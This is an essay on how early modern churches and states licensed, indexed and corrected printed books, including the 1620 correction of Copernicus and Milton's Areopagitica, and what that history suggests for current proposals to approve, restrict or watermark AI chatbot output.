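# What religious licensing of print suggests about authorizing AI outputs

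## Permission to print, and the proposals to authorize AI outputs

From the late fifteenth century, churches and states across Europe controlled what printers could publish. They appointed examiners to read books before printing, drew up lists of forbidden titles, and ordered passages deleted from books they otherwise allowed. Catholic, Protestant and secular rulers all did this in some form. The Roman Catholic Church kept its list of forbidden books in force until 1966. Its bishops still grant the imprimatur (Latin for "let it be printed"), a permission to publish that usually appears in a book's opening pages.

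AI chatbots answer questions on medicine, law, politics and religion. Legislators, companies and professional bodies disagree over whether an institution should approve the chatbots' output, restrict it, or mark where it came from. Authorization covers any act by which an institution approves, certifies, restricts or bans a text or an AI output.

### What printing changed

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Until then, scribes had copied Europe's books by hand, and authorities had controlled what they copied. Popes and councils had condemned heretical writings since the fourth century, and under statutes of 1342 professors at the University of Paris could not give a lecture to the booksellers until the chancellor and the professors of theology had examined it. But no one tried to examine every book. Catholic Answers' *Censorship of Books* (2019),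 which reproduces an early twentieth-century article written from the Church's side, says this was because copies were few and only the learned could use them.

The press made books cheaper, though unevenly. Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* cites figures that put a printed book at about half the price of a handwritten one in Italy around 1470 and in Germany during the following decade. But a large Latin dictionary printed in Mainz in 1460 sold for 41 guilders, as much as three scribes earned in a year.

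Printing also made copies identical, which took people some time to grasp. When a printer finished a mass book for Regensburg in 1485, correctors compared the copies with the cathedral's original one at a time, found no differences, and thanked God for a miracle. Bishops saw that identical copies were useful. Rudolf of Scherenberg, prince-bishop of Würzburg, commissioned a printed breviary (a book of daily prayers) in 1479, and Kawohl argues that he cared more about having the same correct text throughout his diocese than about saving money. But a press could also repeat an error in every copy.

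### Why church authorities feared unsupervised reading

In March 1485 Berthold of Henneberg, archbishop of Mainz, forbade anyone to translate a book into German, or to sell such a translation, until scholars he had appointed had examined it. He thought German lacked the words for what Greek and Latin authors had written about the faith, so translators would have to invent terms or distort the sense. Scripture was also hard to understand without explanation from other writings, and scholars themselves disagreed bitterly over parts of it, so he doubted that "ignorant and unlearned men and women" could find the true meaning alone. The University of Bern's *Media change* adds the worry that lay readers might come to think themselves cleverer than their priests.

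The archbishop's region had recent experience of lay religious teaching. In 1476 Hans Böhm, a shepherd and musician who claimed a divine revelation, preached near Würzburg against the clergy, taxes and differences of rank. Chroniclers reported crowds of up to 40,000. The authorities burned him at the stake that July. Böhm had drawn his following without a press, which perhaps explains why the bishops took the possible effects of printing so seriously.

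The Church saw more at stake than public order, because a reader who took a false meaning from scripture could lose salvation, and a bishop believed he would answer for it. Pope Leo X addressed the danger at the Fifth Lateran Council, a general Church assembly, in May 1515. His decree, given in English in IntraText's *On printing books*, praised printing as an art perfected with God's help, because it let people own many books at small expense. He then complained that some printers were selling books that led readers into error in faith and conduct, and compared the result to medicines mixed with poison. In 1546 the Council of Trent, called in response to the Protestant Reformation, declared the Church's old Latin Bible, the Vulgate, to be the authentic edition, as Hanover Historical Texts Project's *The Council of Trent* records. The council also forbade anyone to interpret scripture against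 the sense held by the Church. According to *From the Acta of the Council of Trent (1545-1563)* (2009), this applied even to interpretations that their holders never meant to publish. The Church was therefore concerned with what people came to believe while reading, as well as with which books circulated.

There were also less elevated motives. Leo X listed damage to the reputations of prominent people among his complaints. Kawohl reads the Mainz edict as a claim to speak for scripture's authors, much as a copyright holder might, and thinks public welfare came second. Economists have argued that the Church was protecting its "market power" in religion, a view that Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) take up in *Freedom of the Press?*, their study of Catholic censorship. These readings are compatible, since a bishop could sincerely fear for his readers' souls and use the same rule to protect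 his own office.

### Three kinds of control

An authority that wanted to control print could act at three points.

A religious authority could require prior approval, or licensing, under which no one may publish a work until an appointed examiner has permitted it. In the Catholic system, an examiner who finds nothing against faith or morals in a text grants the *nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way"), and the bishop then normally gives permission to publish, called the imprimatur.

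The Catholic Church could ban or correct a book after printing. It published lists of prohibited books, each called an Index. Expurgation was milder and let readers have a book once someone had deleted or altered named passages. Under the rules of 1564, for example, notes printed alongside a permitted Bible could circulate after a Catholic theological faculty or the Inquisition had struck out the suspect parts (*Ten Rules Concerning Prohibited Books*, Fordham University).

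It could also require a book to name its makers. The imprint gives a book's printer, place and date of printing, and the decree of 1546 forbade printing religious books without the author's name. Such a rule involves no judgment of the contents. It lets readers see where a book comes from and helps the authorities find the people responsible for it.

Prior approval requires a finished manuscript and an examiner with time to read it. An Index requires books that keep the same title and text long enough for someone to list them. An imprint requires only a maker who is willing or compelled to give a true name.

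The main dates are these:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1479 | Pope Sixtus IV grants the University of Cologne powers to censor printed books, and praises it for already checking irreligious ones |
| 1485 | The archbishop of Mainz requires examination of all translations into German |
| 1487 | Pope Innocent VIII orders bishops everywhere to examine books, with little effect |
| 1515 | The Fifth Lateran Council extends prior approval to every book in every diocese |
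| 1559 | Pope Paul IV issues the first Roman Index |
| 1564 | Pope Pius IV publishes a revised Index with ten general rules, prepared through the Council of Trent |
| 1695 | England's licensing law lapses |
| 1966 | The Roman Index loses its legal force |

Rome was neither the first nor the only authority to control print. Becker and colleagues recount that Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain required permits to print or import books from 1502, and that the University of Paris issued a formal Index in 1544, fifteen years before the pope issued his in 1559. Until then, control was divided among universities, bishops, cities and princes, and its results were uncertain.

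### How a chatbot produces an answer

Unlike a printed book, a chatbot's answer generally does not exist before someone reads it, and much of the argument over whether the old controls could apply to AI depends on this difference.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program containing billions of numbers, called parameters, which its makers set by training it on a very large body of text. When a user types a question, the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, given all the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

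Suppose someone asks who may grant an imprimatur. The model might assign a probability of 60 percent to "The" as the first word, 25 percent to "A", and the rest to thousands of other tokens. If the software draws "A", every later probability shifts to suit a sentence that begins that way. Another user who asks the same question may get "The" and then a different sentence, and the two answers may or may not agree in substance. With only five plausible tokens at each step, a 100-token answer could take 5¹⁰⁰ forms, a number seventy digits long.

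An operator can turn off the random draw so that the model always takes the most probable token, which removes much of the variation between identical requests. But people seldom make identical requests. A reworded question, an earlier remark in the conversation, a document the model has just looked up or a change in the operator's hidden instructions will change the model's input, and so may change the answer.

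So an examiner has no manuscript to read beforehand, unless the operator stores a set of answers and has the chatbot repeat them. The model stays the same between updates, but an answer becomes a fixed text, like a printed page, only when somebody saves or publishes it.

### What the AI proposals would authorize

Current proposals and laws fall into four groups, depending on whether the authority judges individual answers, the model, the company, or the label showing where content came from.

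Approving **individual answers** most closely resembles the old examination of manuscripts. Under an Illinois law of August 2025, a licensed therapist may use AI to generate a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. A qualified person has to read each text, so the work grows with the number of answers.

Control over the **model** applies earlier, to the system that generates the answers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would let the government block the release of an advanced model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. They had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold. Other proposals are weaker. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026)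 reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has circulated a draft under which a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The White House has preferred a voluntary review before release, although *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted in July that it was unclear how voluntary the review would be. All three proposals concern catastrophic harm or security, and none would have an official decide whether a model's account of a religious or political dispute is correct.

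Rules for the **company** govern how a developer behaves. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, is in its second year, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices in carrying it out to matter well beyond California. These laws are very different from an imprimatur, because a developer can comply fully and still release a model that gives poor answers.

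The **source label**, or provenance label, is the modern counterpart of the imprint. It shows where content came from, not whether it is true. A watermark is a pattern placed in AI output as the system generates it, which a detector can find later. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to the timetable in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), since 2 December 2026 this requirement has covered systems that were already on sale before August.

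There are four competing views of what the history of print licensing means for such measures. The first is that approval in advance was a mistake that nobody should repeat. Dickinson (2026) makes a broad version of this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*, claiming that from the press to ChatGPT, lawmakers have met new technology with wonder, then fear, then hasty rules that favour established firms, when the general law on fraud and injury would have been enough. The second is that people who rely on an answer about their health or their faith need someone competent to vouch for it, and that the examiners of books, whatever their faults, at least put their names to a judgment. The third is that regulators should label the source of a text without controlling its content. The fourth is that print is the wrong comparison, because a system that composes a new text for each user has little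 in common with a machine that copies one text for everybody. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) offers a framework for diagnosing analogies of this sort.

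## How a book was approved, corrected or banned

The cardinals who oversaw the Roman Index described their business as "prohibiting, permitting, correcting, and printing books" in letters they sent around the Mediterranean (Marcus, 2020). Catholic officials also burned books, and arguments about print licensing often start there. Marcus's *Forbidden Knowledge* examines how Italian physicians and the Church dealt with each other over banned medical texts, and it draws on Roman archives that the Vatican opened to researchers in 1998.

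### From manuscript to printed book

Under Leo X's decree of 1515, a physician in Bologna who wanted to print a treatise on fevers in 1570 first needed approval from the local inquisitor, a judge who investigated heresy, and from the bishop or a competent person the bishop had appointed. In Rome the examiners were the pope's vicar, who ran the diocese for him, and the Master of the Sacred Palace, the pope's official theologian. The decree covered writings of every kind, so the treatise needed the same approval as a catechism. Monks and friars who wrote on religion also needed permission from their superiors.

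Examiners who approved the manuscript signed a warrant in their own hand. The decree, as IntraText gives it, required them to do this free of charge and without delay or face excommunication, which cut a person off from the Church's sacraments. The pope did not say how many days counted as a delay. He also threatened disobedient printers.

The rules that Pius IV published in 1564 also required the author to sign a copy of the text, which stayed with the examiner, and the written approval to appear at the front of the book (English translation in Internet Modern History Sourcebook, *Council of Trent*). The permission therefore covered one fixed wording, and an official could use the signed copy to check whether the printer had added anything afterwards. In Spain, according to Primary Sources on Copyright, officials did compare the printed text with the manuscript.

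The two Latin formulas belong to the later, standard form of the procedure. Catholic Answers describes the rules in force after 1907, when Pope Pius X had every bishop appoint qualified theologians as official censors. The censor gave the bishop a written verdict. If it was favourable, the bishop granted the imprimatur, and the *nihil obstat* appeared before it with the censor's name. If the bishop refused but thought the author could improve the book, he had to say which points needed correcting. Censors had to judge a book by the Church's defined dogmas and the common teaching of its theologians, not the opinions of their own theological school. An imprimatur therefore covered only doctrine, and a book that had one could still be dull or contain medical errors. Bishops still follow a version of this procedure.

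Under the rules of 1515, if a printer printed books without approval, officials seized them and burned them in public. The printer also had to pay a hundred ducats towards building St Peter's in Rome, could not print for a year, and was excommunicated. If he persisted, his bishop could punish him further.

Pius IV's rules also applied outside the printing house. People who passed around an unapproved manuscript faced the same penalties as printers, and anyone caught with one who would not name its author was treated as the author. Inspectors were to visit print shops and bookshops often. Booksellers had to keep a signed list of their stock and needed permission to sell anything not on it. Travellers had to declare the books they brought into a city, and heirs had to show the books they inherited, or a list of them, before using them.

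### What the Tridentine rules covered

Paul IV's Index of 1559 listed nearly six hundred authors and forbade everything a Protestant had written, whatever the subject. Marcus (2020), in *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books*, counts 47 authors on it who had trained or worked as physicians, nearly all listed for their religion rather than their medicine. The ten rules of 1564, called Tridentine after the Council of Trent, drew finer distinctions.

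| Kind of book | What the rules forbade | What they allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Heretical authors | Everything by founders and leaders of heresies, such as Luther, Zwingli and Calvin; religious books by other heretics | Other heretics' books on non-religious subjects, after Catholic theologians had examined and approved them |
| Bibles in everyday languages | Reading or owning one without written permission | Catholic translations, for readers whose faith the bishop or inquisitor expected to benefit |
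| Obscenity | Books that set out to describe or teach it | Ancient pagan works, for the quality of their style, but never for children |
| Magic and divination | Books on sorcery, necromancy, palm-reading and the mixing of poisons; astrology that claimed certainty about human choices | Observations of nature useful for navigation, farming or medicine |
| Books to be corrected | New printings before correction | Mostly sound books, and reference works such as dictionaries, after the removal of suspect passages |

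The remaining rules kept older condemnations in force, dealt with translations by condemned authors, restricted popular books of religious controversy in the same way as vernacular Bibles, and set out how books were to be approved.

Under several of these rules an official had to judge the reader as well as the book. The rule on Bibles stated that experience had shown that unrestricted reading in everyday languages did more harm than good, because of "the boldness of men". Before granting permission, the bishop or inquisitor was to take advice from the person's priest or confessor about whether scripture was likely to strengthen or unsettle them. Someone who kept such a Bible without permission could not receive absolution, the forgiveness of sins in confession, until they had handed it over. The scope for granting permission soon narrowed, when a note to the rule in a later edition of the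 Index, in Source Library's translation, warned bishops that it gave them no new power to license such Bibles.

According to Bridwell Library's *Index Librorum Prohibitorum*, the list that came with the rules banned all the works of 610 authors, particular works by another 69, and 297 anonymous titles. It gave no reason for any ban, so authors had to ask what was wrong with their books and readers had to guess.

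### Who ran the system

Bishops and inquisitors supervised books locally, and could ban in their own territories even books that the rules seemed to permit. In Rome, the oldest office involved was the Master of the Sacred Palace. Pope Paul III reorganized the Roman Inquisition, also called the Holy Office, in 1542, and it took over the supervision of books and compiled the Index of 1559. In March 1571, without abolishing these older powers, Pius V created the Congregation of the Index, a committee of cardinals that was to keep the list up to date, organize corrections and judge new books.

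In 1618 the Portuguese scholar Agostinho Barbosa published, with the permission of the Portuguese Inquisition, a legal handbook of cross-references to writers on the decrees of the Council of Trent. But the pope had reserved interpretation of those decrees to Rome, where a committee called the Congregation of the Council handled it. In April 1621 that committee debated whether a cross-reference was an interpretation, concluded that it was an implicit one, and banned Barbosa's work together with all printed collections of the committee's own rulings. A month later the Congregation of the Index considered the ban and thought it would be hard to enforce, because it affected many authors and important texts. It decided to give a reading licence to everyone who applied to the Master of the Sacred Palace, so the book was banned but people could still read it. *Beyond Sarpi* (McMahon and Marcus,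 2025) reconstructs the episode from the committees' minutes.

### Why correction was slow

The Congregation of the Index could ban a book without reading it. In 1619 it prohibited a hostile history of the Council of Trent by the Venetian friar Paolo Sarpi before its members had obtained a copy. They based the decision on the title, the false name on the book and its dedication to the Protestant king of England.

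Expurgation took far more labour. Someone had to read the whole book, pick out the offending passages and decide what should replace them, and others had to agree. Then owners all over Italy had to change their copies by hand.

The Church took on this work largely because professionals needed the books. Many of the best editions of Greek medical writers, and the best illustrated books on medicinal plants, came from Protestants such as Leonhart Fuchs and Conrad Gessner. In 1559 Andrea Pasquale, physician to the duke of Tuscany, complained that doctors were losing books they had studied for thirty or forty years, and that this would never have happened if physicians or philosophers had been present when monks drew up the list. Professors at Bologna sent Rome long lists of medical works that had nothing to do with religion and asked for exemptions.

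Pope Clement VIII's Index of 1596 included instructions on who should correct books and how, and the Congregation asked theologians and lay experts across Italy to help. Experts should have been easiest to find in Padua, the greatest centre of medical learning in Europe. But Martin (2021) recounts in *Forbidden knowledge*, a review of Marcus's study, that owners there refused to give up their books for examination and few scholars finished the tedious job of marking passages. Rome and the local committees also coordinated poorly. The philosopher Cesare Cremonini, a professor who did take part, may have joined to win favour with the authorities, and his participation helped him when they later investigated his opinions.

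By contrast, Girolamo Rossi, a physician in Ravenna, saw correcting books as a layman's contribution to Catholic reform. He sent Rome corrections for more than a dozen books and struck references to heretics from his own manuscripts. Rome printed some of his corrections, but many others stayed in the archive.

After a decade of waiting, the Master of the Sacred Palace, Giovanni Maria Guanzelli, produced an expurgatory index on his own in 1607. The single-volume index never became legally binding, but *Review of Forbidden knowledge* (Davies, 2021) notes that licences to read banned books came to require owners to make its corrections in their copies. Rome had the legal authority throughout, but too few people who knew the subject and were willing to do dull work for a censor.

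The corrections concentrated on astrology, demons and signs that an author was Protestant. In a copy of a medical bibliography of 1590, a censor following the Spanish Index of 1612 crossed out the word that described Fuchs's writing on medicines as useful, but left the account of its subject. Elsewhere censors removed the names of Protestant authors, translators and printers while leaving their medicine in place. Marcus argues that nobody expected readers to forget who Fuchs was, and that the deletion marked him as outside the Catholic community.

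Some owners corrected a book by cutting passages out with a blade or covering them in thick ink. Others drew a thin line that left the words readable, or inserted blank paper on which a reader could write them back in. Bored or tired censors often stopped partway through a book.

### Permission to read

A scholar's quicker route was a reading licence, which let a named person own and read books that remained forbidden to everyone else. In 1559 the Master of the Sacred Palace refused the University of Bologna a general licence and told its doctors to apply individually for the books most necessary to their profession. Ippolito Salviani, the pope's physician, had already written to a friend in 1558 that he would need a licence for Gessner's new book on fish and was sure of getting one.

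That friend, the Bologna naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi, had more trouble. In April 1559 another correspondent consoled him after part of his library, probably the religious books, was burned. He received licences in 1566 and in 1595–96, and in 1603 an inquisitor wrote permission in one of his books for him to read it at a particular villa. When the professor Girolamo Mercuriale moved from Bologna to Pisa in 1595, he needed a licence to take his library with him.

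Marcus analysed nearly 6,000 requests for such licences, and physicians made up about a tenth of the people concerned. They asked for medical works and for banned histories, philosophy and astrology that they thought a learned doctor should know. The still-life painter Pietro Paolo Bonzi later included Fuchs's history of plants in his request. Martin cautions that licences went largely to powerful people and to professionals in good standing with the Church. McMahon and Marcus found at least 521 requests for books about the Council of Trent over about twenty years, many of them from bishops, priests, monks and lawyers. Rome almost always granted the bishops' requests. Barbosa had to apply in 1633 for permission to read his own book, and an official struck Sarpi's history from the same list.

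Licence holders usually had to correct their copies, and sometimes had to keep them away from other people. Cardinal Federico Borromeo, archbishop of Milan, was allowed to keep forbidden legal commentaries in the library he had founded only if they did not come into other hands. The commentaries on Trent were unusual in needing no corrections, because Rome worried about who might use them to interpret the council. Applicants also had to explain why they needed the books. Physicians repeatedly argued that their profession was useful to a Christian society and could not work without them, and Marcus thinks having to make this argument helped establish medicine as a field with its own expertise.

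Marcus calls the result a limited form of publication, since the Church was helping some forbidden books to circulate among readers it trusted. That seems right for the people in her records, but the records include only those who applied, not those who read in secret or gave up on a book. Gigliola Fragnito, a historian whose work Marcus cites, concluded that the ban on devotional books in Italian split readers into an educated public and a much more restricted one that knew no Latin. A licensing office that served professors efficiently did not help a shopkeeper who wanted an Italian Bible.

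### Copernicus's book: suspended in 1616, corrected in 1620

Nicolaus Copernicus published *De revolutionibus*, which argues that the earth turns on its axis and circles the sun, in Nuremberg in 1543. A second edition appeared in Basel in 1566, and for decades the Church took no action against either. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran clergyman who oversaw the first printing, had added an unsigned introduction. It told readers that the theory need not be true or even probable so long as it gave correct positions for the planets. Many astronomers used the theory that way.

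In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler and Galileo Galilei argued that the earth really moved. They also argued that the Bible was written in everyday language and should not be used to settle such questions, which took them into theology. Kepler had by then revealed that Osiander wrote the introduction, so nobody could safely assume that Copernicus agreed with it. In 1615 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, one of the Church's leading theologians, advised Galileo's side to speak of the theory hypothetically, as he believed Copernicus had.

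On 5 March 1616 the Congregation of the Index declared that the doctrine of a moving earth was false and contrary to scripture. Its *1616 Decree of the Holy Congregation for the Index against Copernicanism* suspended Copernicus's book "until corrected" and banned outright a tract by the friar Paolo Antonio Foscarini, who had tried to show that the doctrine agreed with the Bible.

*The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (Gingerich, 1981) summarizes an internal report, probably by Cardinal Bonifacio Caetani, that gives the reasons for sparing Copernicus's book. The Church needed astronomy for its calendar, and the book's observations were valuable. Removing the moving earth altogether would destroy the book, so the report proposed changing the passages that asserted the earth's motion to present it as a hypothesis. This would not contradict scripture, because astronomers were used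 to working from suppositions they knew to be false.

The corrections took four years and came to about a dozen changes. The Vatican Observatory has the full text in English. These are typical:

| Place in the book | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Title of book 1, chapter 11 | On the demonstration of the earth's threefold motion | On the hypothesis of that motion, and its demonstration |
| Book 1, chapter 10 | An effect is "correctly" attributed to the earth's motion | It is "consequently" attributed to the earth's motion |
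| End of book 1, chapter 10 | A line praising the vast universe as God's handiwork | Deleted |
| Title of book 4, chapter 20 | "These three stars", counting the earth as one of them | Phrase deleted |

Changing "correctly" to "consequently" turned a claim that the earth moves into a claim about what would follow if it did. Gingerich suggests that the praise of God was removed because it seemed to lend divine approval to the Copernican system. The cardinals considered cutting all of chapter 8, where Copernicus answers the ancient arguments for a motionless earth, but chose to reword it so that scholars could still follow the order of the book. None of the diagrams or calculations changed, so an astronomer could compute the same planetary positions from a corrected copy.

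The Congregation often suspended works "until corrected", but according to Gingerich, it announced the specific corrections itself only for *De revolutionibus*. Owners of other suspended books had to rely on Guanzelli's volume or on local censors, or wait.

Because the instructions were so exact, Gingerich, an astronomer and historian at Harvard, could check which owners had obeyed. He examined nearly every surviving sixteenth-century copy and traced where most had been in 1620. In his 1981 report, 33 of about 400 copies in Europe had the corrections. About 60 percent of the copies that had been in Italy were corrected, but corrected copies were rare elsewhere. He found none in Spain or Portugal and few in France, where Jesuit libraries held many copies. The finished census covered 601 copies, and SpaceNews reported in 2002 that it showed the same pattern, with about 60 percent corrected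 in Italy and virtually none outside it.

These are shares of surviving books. The London Review of Books' *The Book Nobody Read* estimates that the 601 are about half of the copies printed, and nobody knows how owners treated the rest. The Italian figure in the 1981 report also rests on only about 55 books, since 33 corrected copies made up 60 percent of them. Still, the gap between Italy and everywhere else is too large for lost copies to explain easily.

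There were exceptions in both directions. According to the website PCPS-CE, a copy from a Jesuit college, now in Poznań, Poland, has every correction and is marked on its title page as permitted for that reason. Galileo crossed out the passages in his own copy so lightly that he could still read them. Juan de Pineda, who edited a Spanish Index, cut out of his copy a short treatise by Copernicus's pupil Rheticus that the Basel printer had added, but left Copernicus's own text alone. Gingerich concludes that the corrections mostly publicized the theory and that Galileo's trial in 1633 did far more damage. Copernicus's book stayed on the Index until 1835.

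### Jewish and Protestant approval

Jewish communities had a form of prior approval too. In 1554 rabbis and community leaders meeting at Ferrara, in northern Italy, agreed that nobody should print a new Hebrew book without permission from three rabbis and the leaders of a nearby community. The papal authorities had burned the Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, in Rome the year before, so the rabbis had good reason to avoid printing anything that might provoke the Church again. The approval, called a *haskamah* (plural *haskamot*), appeared at the front of the book. Many *haskamot* also protected the printer's investment by forbidding anyone to reprint the work for a number of years. Rabbis generally could not fine a printer or close his shop as a Catholic ruler could, so they threatened to exclude offenders from the community.

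Protestant governments also licensed books, and civil authorities usually had the final say. In Calvin's Geneva, printers needed the city council's permission, and the council consulted ministers on religious books. Elizabeth I's injunctions of 1559 required a licence from the queen, from six of her councillors, or from senior churchmen and university officers. England kept some form of licensing, with interruptions, until 1695.

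In his Catholic Answers article, Joseph Hilgers held that Protestant censorship was arbitrary and inconsistent because Protestant doctrine kept changing, while Catholic censors had a stable teaching to apply. A settled doctrine does give examiners a firm standard, but Catholic censors could still disagree. One Catholic inquisition approved Barbosa's book in 1618, and Rome banned it three years later.

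## The case against approval in advance

In November 1644 the English poet John Milton published *Areopagitica*, an unlicensed pamphlet against licensing. He asked Parliament to withdraw an order of June 1643 that forbade printing any book or pamphlet until an appointed licenser had approved it.

In 1641 Parliament abolished the royal courts that punished printers, and for a time the English press was almost uncontrolled. *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica* (Dobranski, 2012) reports that output rose from 848 titles in 1640 to 3,666 in 1642. Parliament complained that many were libellous or seditious. Its order of 1643 restored licensing but replaced the bishops' examiners with Presbyterian clergy, who wanted a national church without bishops. Milton also had a personal reason to object. He had published an unlicensed tract in favour of divorce, and in August 1644 a preacher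 urged both Houses of Parliament to have it destroyed.

### Milton's arguments and what they assume

Milton began by tracing licensing to the Council of Trent and the Inquisition. He reprinted the approvals from an Italian book, four to a page, to make them look ridiculous. He admitted that bad people can invent useful things, so he offered licensing's origins only as grounds for suspicion. He wrongly claimed that no Reformed city had licensed books, when Calvin's Geneva had done so.

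He also argued that a good licenser would have to be learned and judicious, and that nobody like that would choose to spend his days reading other people's manuscripts in bad handwriting. The job would go to men who were ignorant or careless, or who wanted the fees. An author who thought of improvements while the book was at the press would have to go back to the same licenser each time, or leave them out and publish a worse book.

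The figures partly support Milton. Dobranski counts 34 licensers. At the 1642 rate of publication, each would have had about 108 titles a year, or two a week, on top of his other duties. A diligent man could manage that with short pamphlets but hardly with long books. In 1644 owners registered only 20 percent of the books and pamphlets published, so many probably never sought approval. Milton assumed that a person had to do all the reading. His objection would be weaker if examining a text took little work, or if the authority examined only a few kinds of text.

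Milton also thought that banned ideas would spread by other routes. People learn bad conduct from company, songs and drink, he argued, so a consistent Parliament would have to license every lute and every conversation. He said that Christianity had spread across Asia before anyone wrote a Gospel, and that a royalist newspaper attacking Parliament circulated every week despite the licensing order. He compared licensing to shutting a park gate to keep the crows in, and added that banning a book makes people suspect it contains some truth. But licensing that fails to stop an idea can still slow it down or keep it from some readers, and an authority might settle for that.

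Milton's moral argument was that people become good by meeting error and rejecting it. "I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue", he wrote. A man who believes a true doctrine only because his pastor says so has not made it his own. Milton mocked the rich merchant who hands his religion over to a clergyman, as he might hand his accounts to an agent, and goes back to his shop. The same criticism would apply to someone who hands it over to a chatbot. Milton had in mind adults who had time to compare books and could recover from a mistake. He treated children and "childish men" separately. He thought others could urge them to avoid dangerous books, but no licenser could force them to.

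Milton expected truth to win "in a free and open encounter", which requires that both sides reach the same public and that somebody competent replies. He thought it fairer to publish an opinion openly, where critics can answer it, than to spread it privately from house to house, which he called more dangerous. He also imagined truth as a body that enemies had cut up and scattered, and whose pieces people were still collecting, so no licenser could hold the complete standard against which to judge a new book.

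Milton's last main point was that a licenser's commission obliges him to pass only what people already accept. New truths look odd at first, so he is most likely to stop those. Milton had visited Galileo, by then old and a prisoner of the Inquisition, and heard Italian scholars complain that their country had produced little but flattery for years. The 1620 correction of Copernicus's book fits this account, since the censors softened the claim that contradicted accepted teaching. The argument is weaker against an examiner who looks for one stated defect, such as a wrong dose in a medical handbook.

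### What Milton would still have suppressed

Milton wanted toleration for Protestants who disagreed with one another. He excluded "tolerated popery, and open superstition" because he thought it would destroy other religions and civil government if it could. Most scholars think he meant Roman Catholicism, though Dobranski thinks he meant the elaborate church ritual that Charles I and his archbishop had promoted. Milton also excluded anything absolutely impious or evil.

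Milton accepted punishment after publication. He approved of an earlier order requiring that at least the printer's name be registered, and recommended fire and the executioner for harmful books that appeared without a registered name. Dobranski points out that he never explained who would decide that a published book was harmful, or how.

In 1649 Milton became a secretary to the new republican government, and he regularly licensed one of its newspapers. He probably also approved the Racovian Catechism, a work that denied the Trinity, judging by a parliamentary committee's decision to question him about it in 1652. According to a Dutch ambassador, Milton answered that he had once published a tract against forbidding books and had acted on that opinion. In 1654 he still urged Oliver Cromwell to let people publish at their own risk without an official reading their work first. He seems to have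 consistently objected to inspection before publication, even while he took part in it.

### Blackstone and prior restraint

England's licensing law lapsed in 1695. In 1769 the jurist William Blackstone defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* reproduces. Under this definition, anyone could publish what he liked but had to take the consequences if it was illegal. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *William Blackstone*, Blackstone accepted that the government could punish blasphemous, immoral, schismatic and seditious libels. A writer who needed no licence might still go to prison for criticizing a minister. Bird (2020), in *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech*, disputes the conventional view that Blackstone was accurately summarizing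 what English law had always held.

American courts adopted his distinction, and later gave speakers more protection against punishment as well. A prior restraint is a government order that stops expression before it reaches the public. The Supreme Court first struck one down in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Under a state law, judges could permanently ban a newspaper that had published "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" material from publishing any more of it. Officials had used the law against a paper that linked local politicians to gangsters. The majority reasoned that an editor who wanted to avoid punishment would have to clear future issues with the judge, which amounted to requiring approval in advance. The four dissenting justices saw no prior restraint, because no official had to approve each issue.

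In 1963 the Supreme Court said that any system of prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, which reprints an analysis by Congress's research service, follows the doctrine through later cases. In 1971 the Court refused, by six votes to three, to stop newspapers from printing secret documents about the Vietnam War. But at least five justices thought some prior restraints could be lawful, and Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed one where publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a lower court stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about nuclear weapons. The court lifted the order after the same information appeared elsewhere, which fits Milton's argument that licensing cannot stop ideas from spreading.

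The Court has also allowed one system that closely resembles an imprimatur. In 1961 it let Chicago's film censors refuse permits to films they found obscene. Later rulings required the censor to prove obscenity, allowed only a judge to impose a final ban, and required a quick decision. An American law requiring approval of AI systems would probably need similar safeguards if courts treated what it controlled as speech.

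### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

By the autumn of 2026, courts had not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a company's chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling was an early one from a trial court and does not bind other courts.

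Companies and plaintiffs have since argued the point in several cases. A woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University blames ChatGPT for helping the gunman prepare, and she argues in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In July 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. Techdirt, a news site that usually opposes speech regulation, condemns the software in *strict scrutiny* but calls the law far too broad. That August, a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies in a case about social media feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a platform's decision to remove a post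 but not its decision to recommend one. A similar division could matter for chatbots, whose makers both block answers and shape them.

Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that letting government determine what answers an AI can give is clearly worse than treating it as such. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said at a congressional briefing that some of the choices developers make are expressive and that no extreme answer is right (transcript in NetCaucus 2026). But she too saw the largest danger in officials who want to control which viewpoints people see.

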